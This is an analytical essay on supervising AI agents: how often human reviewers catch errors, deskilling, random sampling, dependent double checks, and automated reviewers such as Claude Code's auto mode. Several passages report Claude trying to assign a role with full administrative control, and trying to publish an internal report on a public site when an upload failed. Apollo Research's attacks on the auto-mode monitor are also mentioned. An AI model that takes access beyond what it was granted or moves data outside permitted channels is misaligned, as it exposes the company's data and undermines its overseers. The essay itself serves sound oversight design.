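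A more important limit for supervisors is that the participants disagreed with the argument before they read it, because they believed they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues argue that people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion and only superficially when they agree, whoever wrote it. A clerk who reads "Invoice matches purchase order" before forming a view has nothing to disagree with, so the fact that an agent did the work won't make her critical of it.

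The clerk might be more critical if she first wrote down what she expected to pay. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly recommend that reviewers record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation. For an invoice this could take a few seconds, but the clerk would need to work from the delivery note, because an amount taken from the agent's summary would only repeat the agent's assumption.

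### Proofreading your own writing

There is weaker evidence than commonly assumed for the idea that writers can't proofread their own work because they see what they meant to write. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*, tracked students' eyes as they proofread. In the first of two experiments, students were no worse at finding errors in their own text than in other people's. In the second, students first studied their own text to make it overly familiar. They were then slightly worse at finding errors in it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

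*Proofreading familiar text* found in three experiments that people detected errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. The third experiment indicated that they were processing the text more efficiently rather than skipping part of the work.

This result differs from the research on control rooms and logic problems because the errors are different. Someone who can spell can check their own typing against the correct spelling, but the author of a faulty plan may have no correct plan to compare it with. A fresh reader therefore adds less when looking for misprints than when looking for false assumptions. That is a reason for a company to have software check the arithmetic and account numbers, and to have a second person check whether the agent relied on the right evidence.

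Even someone reading a text for the first time can focus on its meaning and miss surface errors. In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) gave 16 Japanese students ten pages with 20 misprints. Half were surface errors, such as a wrong character or a missing letter. The other half produced a real word that didn't fit the context, such as "nurse" where the passage needed "doctor". The students worked alone and didn't know which kinds of error to expect. On average, they found 3.9 of the ten contextual errors but only 2.4 of the ten surface errors.

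Students who took longer found more contextual errors. They also tended to find fewer surface errors, but this relationship fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers think slow readers were following the meaning and mentally filling in the right characters. Pairs who discussed the text found about half of all the errors, and nearly all their advantage was in surface errors.

A supervisor who reads an agent's trace as a story might follow the reasoning from one step to the next and miss a digit that changed along the way. Reading more slowly wouldn't necessarily help, because she would still be following the reasoning rather than checking the digits.

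### How many errors checkers find

Peer reviewers at academic journals check work they did not do, and two experiments at the *British Medical Journal* measured how well they find its weaknesses. In one, reported in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight on average, and 16% mentioned none.

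Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later ran a larger study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, with 607 reviewers. Each of three test papers contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, before any training. Some then received training, either in person or with a self-study package. The averages for the next two papers were 2.7 and 3.0, and the training had only a small effect.

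Researchers have run comparable experiments with software and spreadsheets. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven. For *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight errors.

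| Material | People checking alone | Errors | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical paper (Godlee and colleagues) | Journal reviewers | 8 | 25% |
| Medical paper (Schroter and colleagues) | Journal reviewers | 9 | 29% |
| Japanese text (Nihei and colleagues) | Students | 20 | 32% |
| Web application (Edmundson and colleagues) | Hired developers | 7 | 33% |
| Spreadsheet (Panko) | Students | 8 | 63% |

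Students were better at finding errors in a spreadsheet than established researchers were at finding them in a medical paper, and ability doesn't easily explain the difference. A checker can recalculate every cell in a small spreadsheet and compare the answers. A reviewer judging a clinical trial has to know how the researchers should have run it and decide which of many possible faults to look for.

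The figures for journals may understate how many errors reviewers noticed. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection and stop there, and one who sees a minor fault may not report it. The low figure is still a fair measure of how many errors a journal learns about from one review.

In the experiments on agents' work, participants repaired 39% of the silent defects in agent-written code and caught 13 of 24 wrong answers from Microsoft's web-browsing agent. Both rates fall within the range for people who check one another's work. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but nothing here suggests that people are uniquely bad at reviewing agents' work. Companies that find these rates disappointing may have long overestimated how many errors their staff catch in each other's work.

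An agent can produce much more work than a person, though. A clerk who makes 200 payments and catches most of her own slips leaves relatively few errors for a checker. If an agent prepares 2,000 payments with the same share of errors and the checker still finds 40% of the errors, ten times as many get past the checker.

### What people miss when they only watch

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what happens to people who stop doing a task and watch a machine do it. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some worked unaided, while others had a computer system that offered advice or, at the highest level of automation, made the decision itself. The system then failed, and all participants had to make decisions without it.

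People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. The researchers also questioned participants to measure their situation awareness, a person's grasp of the facts around her and what they mean. Those who had only watched knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant for the task. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information.

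This loss affects a supervisor's recognition of errors more than her looking or noticing. She can read every line of a trace, remember the figures, and still not see that "received" is weak evidence of delivery. If a manager tested her attention by asking what the trace contained, she would answer well. However, the experiment measured how people took over from a failed system, not how they reviewed finished work. A reviewer usually has more time to rebuild her understanding, if she knows she needs to.

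The study of altitude deviations gives mixed support to the idea that doing the work keeps people informed. The pilot at the controls detected 104 deviations and the other pilot 77, which fits the idea, but the pilot at the controls also has the most direct duty to watch the altitude. Crews on highly automated aircraft detected about 100 of 186 deviations, compared with about 70 of 185 for crews on conventional aircraft, so automation doesn't always leave people less able to catch an error. Newer cockpits may have had clearer displays and alarms, or the two kinds of aircraft may have produced different errors.

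Those crews had also learned to fly by hand, had instruments that did not depend on the autopilot's own reports, and knew which altitude they were supposed to reach. A supervisor who sees only the agent's summary has much less information for catching errors.

### How much expertise helps

Knowing the subject should help at every step of catching an error. An expert knows where to look, has a reference to compare the work with, and can tell a real problem from a harmless oddity.

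The silent-defect study supports this. The participants least proficient in Python repaired 17% of the defects, the middle group repaired 39% and the most proficient group repaired 57%. However, the groups were small. If the 71 cases were divided evenly, each group had about 24, and four more repairs would have raised its rate by 17 percentage points. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, although it would be surprising if proficiency made no difference.

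Even the most proficient group left 43% of the defects in place. Their knowledge of Python could help them test the code and understand the result, but they couldn't infer from it that refunds reduce a balance or that back-to-back classes should stay separate. Those requirements were in the task description, and participants had to think of testing them.

Edmundson and colleagues found that more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective at finding security flaws. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some of their apparent skill was a greater willingness to report flaws. Years of experience are also a crude measure of what a reviewer knows. A developer can write web applications for a decade without learning much about how people attack them, and an accountant can know tax law thoroughly without knowing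 that a particular warehouse marks orders as received on the planned date.

When a company chooses who will supervise an agent, seniority is a poor substitute for knowledge of the specific work. A clerk who remembers that a supplier billed for missing goods in March may review that supplier's invoices better than the finance director would. However, she may not still have such knowledge after several years of supervising.

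### Whether supervisors lose their skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, then leave a person to monitor the system and take over when it fails. People lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who spends years monitoring may have lost some of her skill by the time she has to take over. She then needs more skill than usual, because the system tends to fail in situations its designers did not foresee.

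Bainbridge also warned that the next generation of people monitoring an automated plant would never have run it by hand, whereas the first generation had and could draw on that experience. Companies that use agents are still in the first generation, because most of the clerks, lawyers and programmers who check agents' work today learned to do the same work without agents.

The most discussed recent evidence that experts lose skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at examinations that doctors had done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the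 three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

The fall of six percentage points within months is worrying because these doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors might have found fewer growths with or without AI. The study concerns noticing, since the doctors were still looking at the same part of the body and knew what an adenoma was. It did not test whether they became worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

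People who learn with AI assistance may never acquire the skill of catching errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the task significantly faster. The widest gap was on questions about debugging, a skill people need to find faults in an agent's code.

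People who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write everything, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a larger trial in mathematics, tested the design of the tool directly. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students either an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later unaided exam than the group without AI. The version with hints largely removed the harm.

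Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that supervising itself, as well as disuse, weakens the abilities a supervisor needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). People who rely on automation have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and doubt what they read. They become worse at judging the agent, approve more readily, and become less involved in the work. If developers then treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

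This is a position paper, and some of its claims have more support than others. There is good evidence that people who hand over a task can lose practice at it, but much less from studies that measure how many errors people catch over months of reviewing agents. For instance, the paper cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with AI is different from checking one. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility they have not observed.

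Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will learn to supervise agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it.

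A stronger reply is that reviewing can itself be practice if people find out how they did. Participants in the silent-defect study improved in the second round, after seeing their earlier results. If reviewing always made people worse, one would expect them to have declined. We can't tell from two rounds what happens over years, and familiarity with the tasks may have helped. But if supervisors do get worse at reviewing on the job, the lack of feedback may be part of the reason.

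The planted-error experiments also show that missed errors can't all be blamed on lost skill. In 1998, journal reviewers missed about three quarters of the planted errors, even though they were active researchers and no AI was involved. A company's supervisors could likewise miss most errors even if its employees kept all their expertise.

Better displays are another proposed solution. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these can help, but argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that the reader can judge it. They want companies to have supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, and to rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. The invoice clerk, for example, could handle ten of every 200 invoices from start to finish. She would go back to fetching the delivery notes and typing the bank details, and she would hear from the warehouse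 when something was missing. If she drew the ten at random and worked through them before seeing the agent's results, she would also learn how often her results differ from the agent's.

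## Choosing what to review and adding a second check

Few companies can review everything their agents do, since just reading the output can take more than a working week. Instead, they can sort actions by risk, review a plan before the work starts, check a random sample of finished runs, or use software to flag suspicious runs for people to examine. They can also add a second check, but it usually helps less than the share of errors it catches on its own would suggest, because two checkers tend to miss the same errors.

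### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It also takes medium-risk actions without waiting for approval, but the software notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval first. Software outside the agent enforces the tiers, so the agent can't skip a check by misjudging an action. For example, an invoice agent could read documents freely, notify a clerk when it sends a query to a supplier, and wait for the clerk's approval before it pays.

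The amount at stake can matter more than the error rate in choosing what to review. Suppose the company makes 1,900 small payments a month, averaging €200, and 100 large ones, averaging €20,000. If 2% of the small payments and 1% of the large ones are wrong, and each error costs the full amount, the expected loss is €4 on a small payment and €200 on a large one. A clerk who catches half of the errors saves an average of €2 for each small payment she reviews and €100 for each large one. She should start with the large payments, although a smaller share of them are wrong.

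An error does less harm if the company can undo it, since someone only has to notice and repair it. But some actions can be undone only for a while. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details, the clerk can change them back until the next payment goes out, so the change belongs in the same tier as the payment that will rely on it. Small actions also add up. An agent that may issue credits of up to €50 unsupervised can give away €20,000 in 400 credits, so the company needs a daily limit as well as a limit per action.

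The type of action is only a rough guide to its stakes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or leak the company's code. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A rule that let the agent assign roles would not have stopped this attempt.

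A company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. AWS recommends that, after a set time, the software pass the request to another reviewer or fall back to a safe default. Waiting isn't always safe, though. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, describes a hospital patient who waited many hours for her feed because staff had to complete a check first, and the delay significantly affected her health.

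### Reviewing one plan instead of 200 payments

A plan lets a reviewer judge many actions at once. If an agent is about to pay 200 invoices and plans to treat an order status as proof of delivery, the same mistake will affect every payment. Reviewing the plan for 20 minutes takes a clerk six seconds per payment, and she can correct the mistake before any money leaves. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than single actions.

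The plan won't show the reviewer that the agent will misread a figure on invoice 141, or what the agent will do when a step fails. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user how to proceed. A reviewer could have reasonably approved the original plan, because it would have named only the internal drive. Approval should therefore lapse when the agent departs from the plan, and a person, or at least an automated reviewer, should review the change.

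### How many runs to sample

Risk tiers and plan reviews depend on somebody foreseeing what could go wrong. Reviewing a random sample can reveal problems nobody thought of, if the reviewer recognises them.

Let p be the share of runs that are faulty, d the reviewer's catch rate, and n the number of runs she reviews. One review leads to a discovery only if the run is faulty and she notices the fault, which has a probability of p × d, or pd. The chance that a review finds nothing is 1 − pd, and the chance that n reviews all find nothing is (1 − pd)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty run is therefore:

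1 − (1 − pd)^n

For a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty run, (1 − pd)^n must be at most 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − pd). If 1% of runs are faulty and the reviewer catches half of them, pd is 0.005 and she needs 598 reviews. A perfect reviewer would need 299. When pd is small, n is approximately 3 ÷ pd.

| Share of runs that are faulty | Reviews needed if she catches every fault | If she catches 50% | If she catches 25% |
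|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 11,982 |

The formula assumes that the reviewer picks runs at random from a much larger number. It fails if she picks only short runs or only those from a quiet Friday. The catch rate, d, must also be the rate for the kinds of fault the agent makes. A reviewer may find half of all wrong sums but never notice a missing delivery note. If skipped delivery notes are the agent's only fault, her d is zero, and no sample will be large enough to reveal them.

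A sample large enough to find at least one faulty run can still miss most of them. If 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, 598 reviews will uncover about three and leave about 97 in place. Sampling is therefore better for discovering errors with a common cause than for stopping individual errors. Once the clerk finds one payment without a delivery note, they can find all the others with a simple search of the action logs.

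A clerk who reviews an agent's payments will find the causes of errors sooner if she checks the agent's procedure as well as its results. Suppose the agent skips the delivery note in 20% of its runs, and 5% of deliveries are short. Only 1% of runs then end in a wrong payment. If the clerk compares amounts with what the company really owed and catches half of the errors, she needs 598 reviews for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If she looks for the skipped step instead, with the same catch rate, she needs 29.

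When a sample has no findings, a company that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate can't tell whether the agents worked well or the reviewers missed their faults. If 598 random reviews turn up nothing, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of runs contain a fault that the reviewer would catch. That puts the share of faulty runs below 1% if she catches half of the faults, but up to 5% of runs could be faulty if she catches only one in ten.

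### Sending flagged runs to people

Software can direct people to the runs that most need attention. It might flag a payment with no delivery note in the log, a run that took five times as long as usual, or a run in which an automated reviewer blocked an action.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty and the software flags 500 runs, including 60 of the faulty ones. A reviewer who reads all 500 and catches half of the faults will find 30. If she read 500 randomly chosen runs instead, she would find two or three. Faults are also more common among the flagged runs (12% instead of 1%), which should make her less inclined to assume that nothing is wrong.

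The other 40 faulty runs are among the 9,500 that the software didn't flag. If people review only flagged runs, they will never see these 40, and their records will make it look as if the software finds every fault. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged runs can correct this impression, but rare faults take many reviews to find. At the same catch rate, the reviewer would need 1,422 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40. A smaller sample can still reveal a serious gap. If 3% of the unflagged runs were faulty, 200 reviews would give the same chance of finding at least one.

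Reviewers might therefore sensibly spend most of their time on flagged and high-stakes runs and reserve a fixed share for random ones. Reviewing random runs will look like the least productive part of the work, and someone will probably propose cutting it, but it is the only way to check whether the risk tiers and flags pick out the right runs.

### Why two checkers miss the same errors

Two reviewers' misses are rarely independent. If they were independent and each reviewer caught half of the errors, the second would catch half of what the first missed, and together they would find 75%.

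The standard treatment of this problem is Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a guide for engineers who estimate how often operators make mistakes. Swain and Guttmann describe complete independence between a worker and the person checking the work as "most unusual". A checker who believes a colleague is reliable expects to find no errors, and may then overlook one in plain view.

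The handbook sets out five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second person fails when the first has failed. In these formulas, k is the second person's failure rate if the two are independent. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates the formulas as below. The last two columns apply them to two checkers who each miss half of the errors.

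| Dependence | Chance that the second checker also misses | If k is 50% | Errors the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 52.5% | 73.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100.0% | 50.0% |

The table also implies that, for errors the first checker missed, the second checker keeps 95% of her usual catch rate under low dependence, about 86% under moderate, half under high and none under complete dependence. The loss is most serious for good checkers. Two people who each miss 10% of errors would together let through 10 errors in 1,000 if they worked independently, but 55 under high dependence.

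Dependence can also come from a shared mistake at the start. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who sets up test equipment and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. If his errors were independent and he had a 1 in 100 chance of getting each instrument wrong, he would get all three wrong once in a million jobs. But if he sets up the equipment badly, all three instruments appear to need adjusting. Swain and Guttmann assume that he makes a setup error once in 100 jobs, adjusts the first instrument without suspecting anything, and becomes suspicious at the second nine times out of ten. If he isn't suspicious by then, he adjusts the third as well. All three instruments are then wrong once in 1,000 jobs, a thousand times as often. An unverified order status can cause the same problem, since the agent, the automated reviewer and the clerk may all rely on it.

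Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem, because repeated checks find fewer errors than independent ones would. Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment by Harris and Chaney (1969) in which electronics inspectors found 45% of the defects in the first inspection, about 15% more in each of the next two, and almost nothing new after the sixth. Three independent inspections would have found about 83% of the defects, but these found 75%. The inspectors also knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks to do worse in a working plant. They advise analysts to assume high dependence between successive checkers and to give no credit for a third.

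The percentages in the formulas are less trustworthy than the idea behind them. Swain and Guttmann said they relied on judgement where they lacked data, and Yang and Park note that engineers have used the same values for more than four decades without a documented basis. Yang and Park therefore estimated dependence from the errors of student operators on a simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, on a scale where low dependence is 5% and high dependence is 50%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them, so the true values remain very uncertain. The estimates also measure dependence between one operator's successive actions, which may be higher than dependence between two different people.

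### Making the second check different

Swain and Guttmann illustrate how to reduce dependence between a first attempt and a check. A man who adds up a column of figures for his tax return and then adds it again in the same direction will probably repeat his mistakes. Adding it from the bottom up the second time is better, and repeating the work a day later without looking at the first attempt is better still. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he is likely to misunderstand it again the next day.

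When the model behind an agent checks its own answer, it may repeat the same mistake. A different model may correct arithmetic errors, but catching a false assumption usually takes other evidence, such as a delivery note.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Interruptions had no detectable effect.

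The experiment compared two ways of double-checking, so it doesn't show how much either adds to a single careful check. Half an hour is also too short to show whether colleagues stay independent after months of learning to trust each other. Still, the result favours having both people record a verdict on important work before either hears the other's, and then discuss the cases on which they differ. The finding about matching suggests giving them something definite to compare, such as the number of cartons on two documents, instead of asking whether the payment seems right.

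Double checks in hospitals can easily lose their independence. Human Reliability distinguishes independent double checks of medicines from primed ones, in which the first person gives the second an idea of what to expect. It cites a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff independently double-checked only 1% of the doses they gave. It also cites a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. If independent checks are similarly rare in other hospitals, that finding may reflect primed checks more than independent ones. *Check Mate*, by Watson and Sides, finds that high-hazard industries also trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work.

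The form of the check matters as well as its independence. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a routine checker misses one error in 10 with a written list and one in 5 without. They put the figure at one in 20 for a special, one-off check, because an unusual request makes people more alert, and at one in 100 when the checker has to take a measurement. These estimates apply only to things that anyone can see without interpretation, so they are far too optimistic for most reviews of an agent's reasoning. Their order is still informative. For example, a clerk who has to enter the number of cartons from the delivery note is closer to taking a measurement than one who ticks a box marked "delivery confirmed".

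A second check may also weaken the first. Suppose a clerk normally catches 60% of errors but catches only 45% when she relaxes because a colleague will also check the work. The colleague's usual rate is also 60%, but high dependence between the two checks halves it, so he catches 30% of the errors she missed. Together they catch 61.5% of all errors, barely more than the clerk would catch alone at her usual rate.

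### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code, people and software judged the same 1,053 commands. The published counts are enough to rebuild the full table of both sets of judgments and measure the dependence between them.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
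| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. With the testers as a second check, the total rises by six commands, to 89.6%.

The testers' low catch rate explains only part of this. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that it let through, or 13.6%. They refused six, or 5.2%. By Yang and Park's method, that corresponds to a dependence of about 62%, above the handbook's high level. Because the estimate is based on only six refusals, the true figure could plausibly be from about 20% to 86%. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

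At that rate, a second check would be a poor use of time. If people on the team with 25,000 prompts a year, 25 of them for dangerous actions, answered every prompt in addition to auto mode, they would stop one more dangerous action about every seven years. At 16 seconds a prompt, those seven years of prompts would take them nearly 800 hours. People at work might do better than the testers, who had nothing of their own at risk, but they would have to do many times better to justify the time.

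The benefit of a second check also depends on how a company combines it with the first. The total of 943 applies only if either check can stop a command on its own. But after a block, Claude may ask the user, who can still allow the action. If every block had led to such a request and the testers had answered as before, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would have stayed blocked. People would probably look harder at a request that comes with a warning, but the experiment didn't test this. Anthropic avoids the problem for a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, because auto mode never approves them. A user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

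The result may not hold for errors that can't be recognized without knowledge of the business. The planted commands were clearly dangerous from their text, so a model trained on a lot of code had enough information to judge them. But a payment for 40 cartons looks ordinary even if only 36 arrived. The clerk may know that the warehouse complained on Tuesday, or that the contract with this supplier ended last month. The automated reviewer can't use these facts unless someone has written them down where it can read them.

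Suppose an automated reviewer catches 60 of 100 invoice errors, mainly duplicates and wrong sums, and a clerk catches 30, mainly short deliveries and expired contracts. If the software missed 20 of the errors she catches, adding her check raises the total from 60 to 80, even though she catches only half as many errors as the software. To judge a second checker, a company needs to know how many errors only that checker catches. It can find out by having both check the same work and filling in a table like the one above.

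People can give an automated reviewer some of the knowledge they would use themselves. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the automated reviewer more context, including who could see a code repository and rules about which data it could share. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An accounts department could similarly give its automated reviewer the contracts and warehouse records, leaving the clerk to check for things that aren't recorded in any file.

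### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The sampling formula requires a catch rate, which a company can't measure from ordinary work because no one knows how many errors went unnoticed. The company can estimate the rate by planting errors and seeing how many its reviewers find.

For years, airport X-ray machines have inserted pictures of weapons and bombs into images of passengers' bags, usually in 1% to 4% of them, and recorded whether the screener reacts. When a screener reports something suspicious, the machine immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted picture. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

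*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. It compared four years of data from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to catch the real items.

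Earlier evidence was less encouraging. Buser and colleagues mention one study that found a correlation of only 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one data set and none in another. In other research, screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic. Planted invoice errors could have the same problem. If every one is an absurd amount or a misspelt supplier, clerks will learn to spot the plants, and their scores won't measure how well they catch short deliveries.

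Scores also become more reliable as each person is tested on more planted images. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects skill rather than luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of at least 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. If nearly everyone finds nearly everything, the scores can't separate good screeners from average ones. Buser and colleagues cite advice that tests with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9. By the formula they use, if 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 would take about 171 images and reaching 0.9 about 386.

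Few offices could collect that many. If a clerk reviews 200 invoices a month and 3% of them contain a planted error, she sees six planted errors a month and needs almost 17 months to reach 100. Ten clerks would reach 100 in less than two months. One hundred tests are enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, as the sampling formula requires, but too few to rank the ten clerks.

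If the team finds 50 of the 100 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Then 598 random reviews without a finding would put the upper limit on the share of faulty runs somewhere between 0.8% and 1.25%. The reliability of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. The best errors to plant are those the company has caught late in the past, such as short deliveries, duplicate invoices and changed account numbers.

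Planted errors must also be harmless. Anthropic's experiment ensured this by changing only the text of the prompt. An accounts department would need software that holds back the planted payment even if the clerk approves it. The test should also include invoices already confirmed to be sound, so that it measures false alarms.

The tests may improve people's performance by making errors less rare and giving people feedback. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with newly trained airport screeners. Banned objects were scarce in the first three sets of images, plentiful in the fourth and scarce again in the fifth. Screeners found a larger share of them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. The experiment was too short to show whether the improvement would last through months of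 work, and periods with many banned objects can also raise false alarms.

### Measuring how much of the work oversight covers

Oversight coverage is the share of an agent's work that gets checked, and it depends heavily on what a company counts as a check. The software company that He and colleagues studied could have reported 21% if it counted human reviews with a written comment, or 84% if it counted automated reviews.

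Approval settings are a poor guide to which actions get reviewed. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company could therefore have a policy requiring approval prompts while many of its riskiest commands ran without one. Claude Code's auto mode partly fixes this by ignoring permissions broad enough to let any program run, so those commands still go to the automated reviewer.

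Counts of blocked actions are hard to interpret too. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. The figure shows that the check is blocking some actions, but someone would have to review a sample of the blocks to know whether they were right, and a separate sample of permitted actions to learn what it missed.

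Measuring coverage by single actions can also miss problems that arise when actions combine. In its February study, Anthropic had to analyse actions from its public developer interface in isolation and couldn't reconstruct how they formed longer sequences. A company's own figures may have the same weakness. If one person approves the creation of a file and another approves an email with that file attached, the records show two reviewed actions, even if neither person knew that the file contained confidential data.

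The most useful measures weight the work by the losses that errors could cause and include the catch rate. In the company with 1,900 small payments and 100 large ones, if the clerk reviews only the large ones, she covers 5% of the payments but 84% of the money. Her share of the expected losses is smaller, at 72%, because the large payments have a lower error rate. If she catches half of the errors, her reviews prevent 36% of the expected losses, or about €10,000 out of €27,600 a month.

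## Authority that lasts for days or weeks

An approval prompt covers one action, but a company can also authorize an agent once and let it act for weeks. The person who authorized it may never see the hundreds of decisions the agent then makes.

A grant of authority that lasts for days or weeks has several parts. The instruction states what the agent should achieve. Credentials give it access to other systems, and limits cap what it may spend or change there. The authority ends on an expiry date unless someone renews it, and a means of withdrawal lets someone end it sooner.

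Software can enforce some of these parts better than others. An ordering system can refuse an order above €6,000 because it only has to compare two numbers, but it can't check whether the order is what the buyer wanted. Credentials and limits therefore usually permit much more than the instruction covers, so an agent can place a wrong order without exceeding its permissions.

### Three weeks of ordering filters

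Suppose Marta, a purchasing clerk, sets up an agent on day 1 with this instruction: "Keep the warehouse stocked with the usual filters for three weeks. If the price rises by more than 5%, find an equivalent from another approved supplier." She lets it order from any approved supplier without asking her, up to €6,000 per order and €25,000 in total. Its authority expires at the end of day 21.

| Day | Event |
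|---|---|
| 2 | The agent orders 40 cartons at €120 each, for €4,800 |
| 7 | The price is now €126, and the agent orders 40 cartons for €5,040 |
| 10 | Marta goes on leave for two weeks and asks her manager, Jonas, to keep an eye on the agent |
| 12 | The price is now €132, and the agent orders 40 cartons for €5,280 |
| 15 | The supplier quotes €139, so the agent asks a subordinate agent to find an equivalent filter for less |
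| 16 | The agent orders 40 cartons of the suggested filter at €112 each, for €4,480 |

The new filters are the right size but too coarse for the company's paint shop, and the supplier doesn't accept returns.

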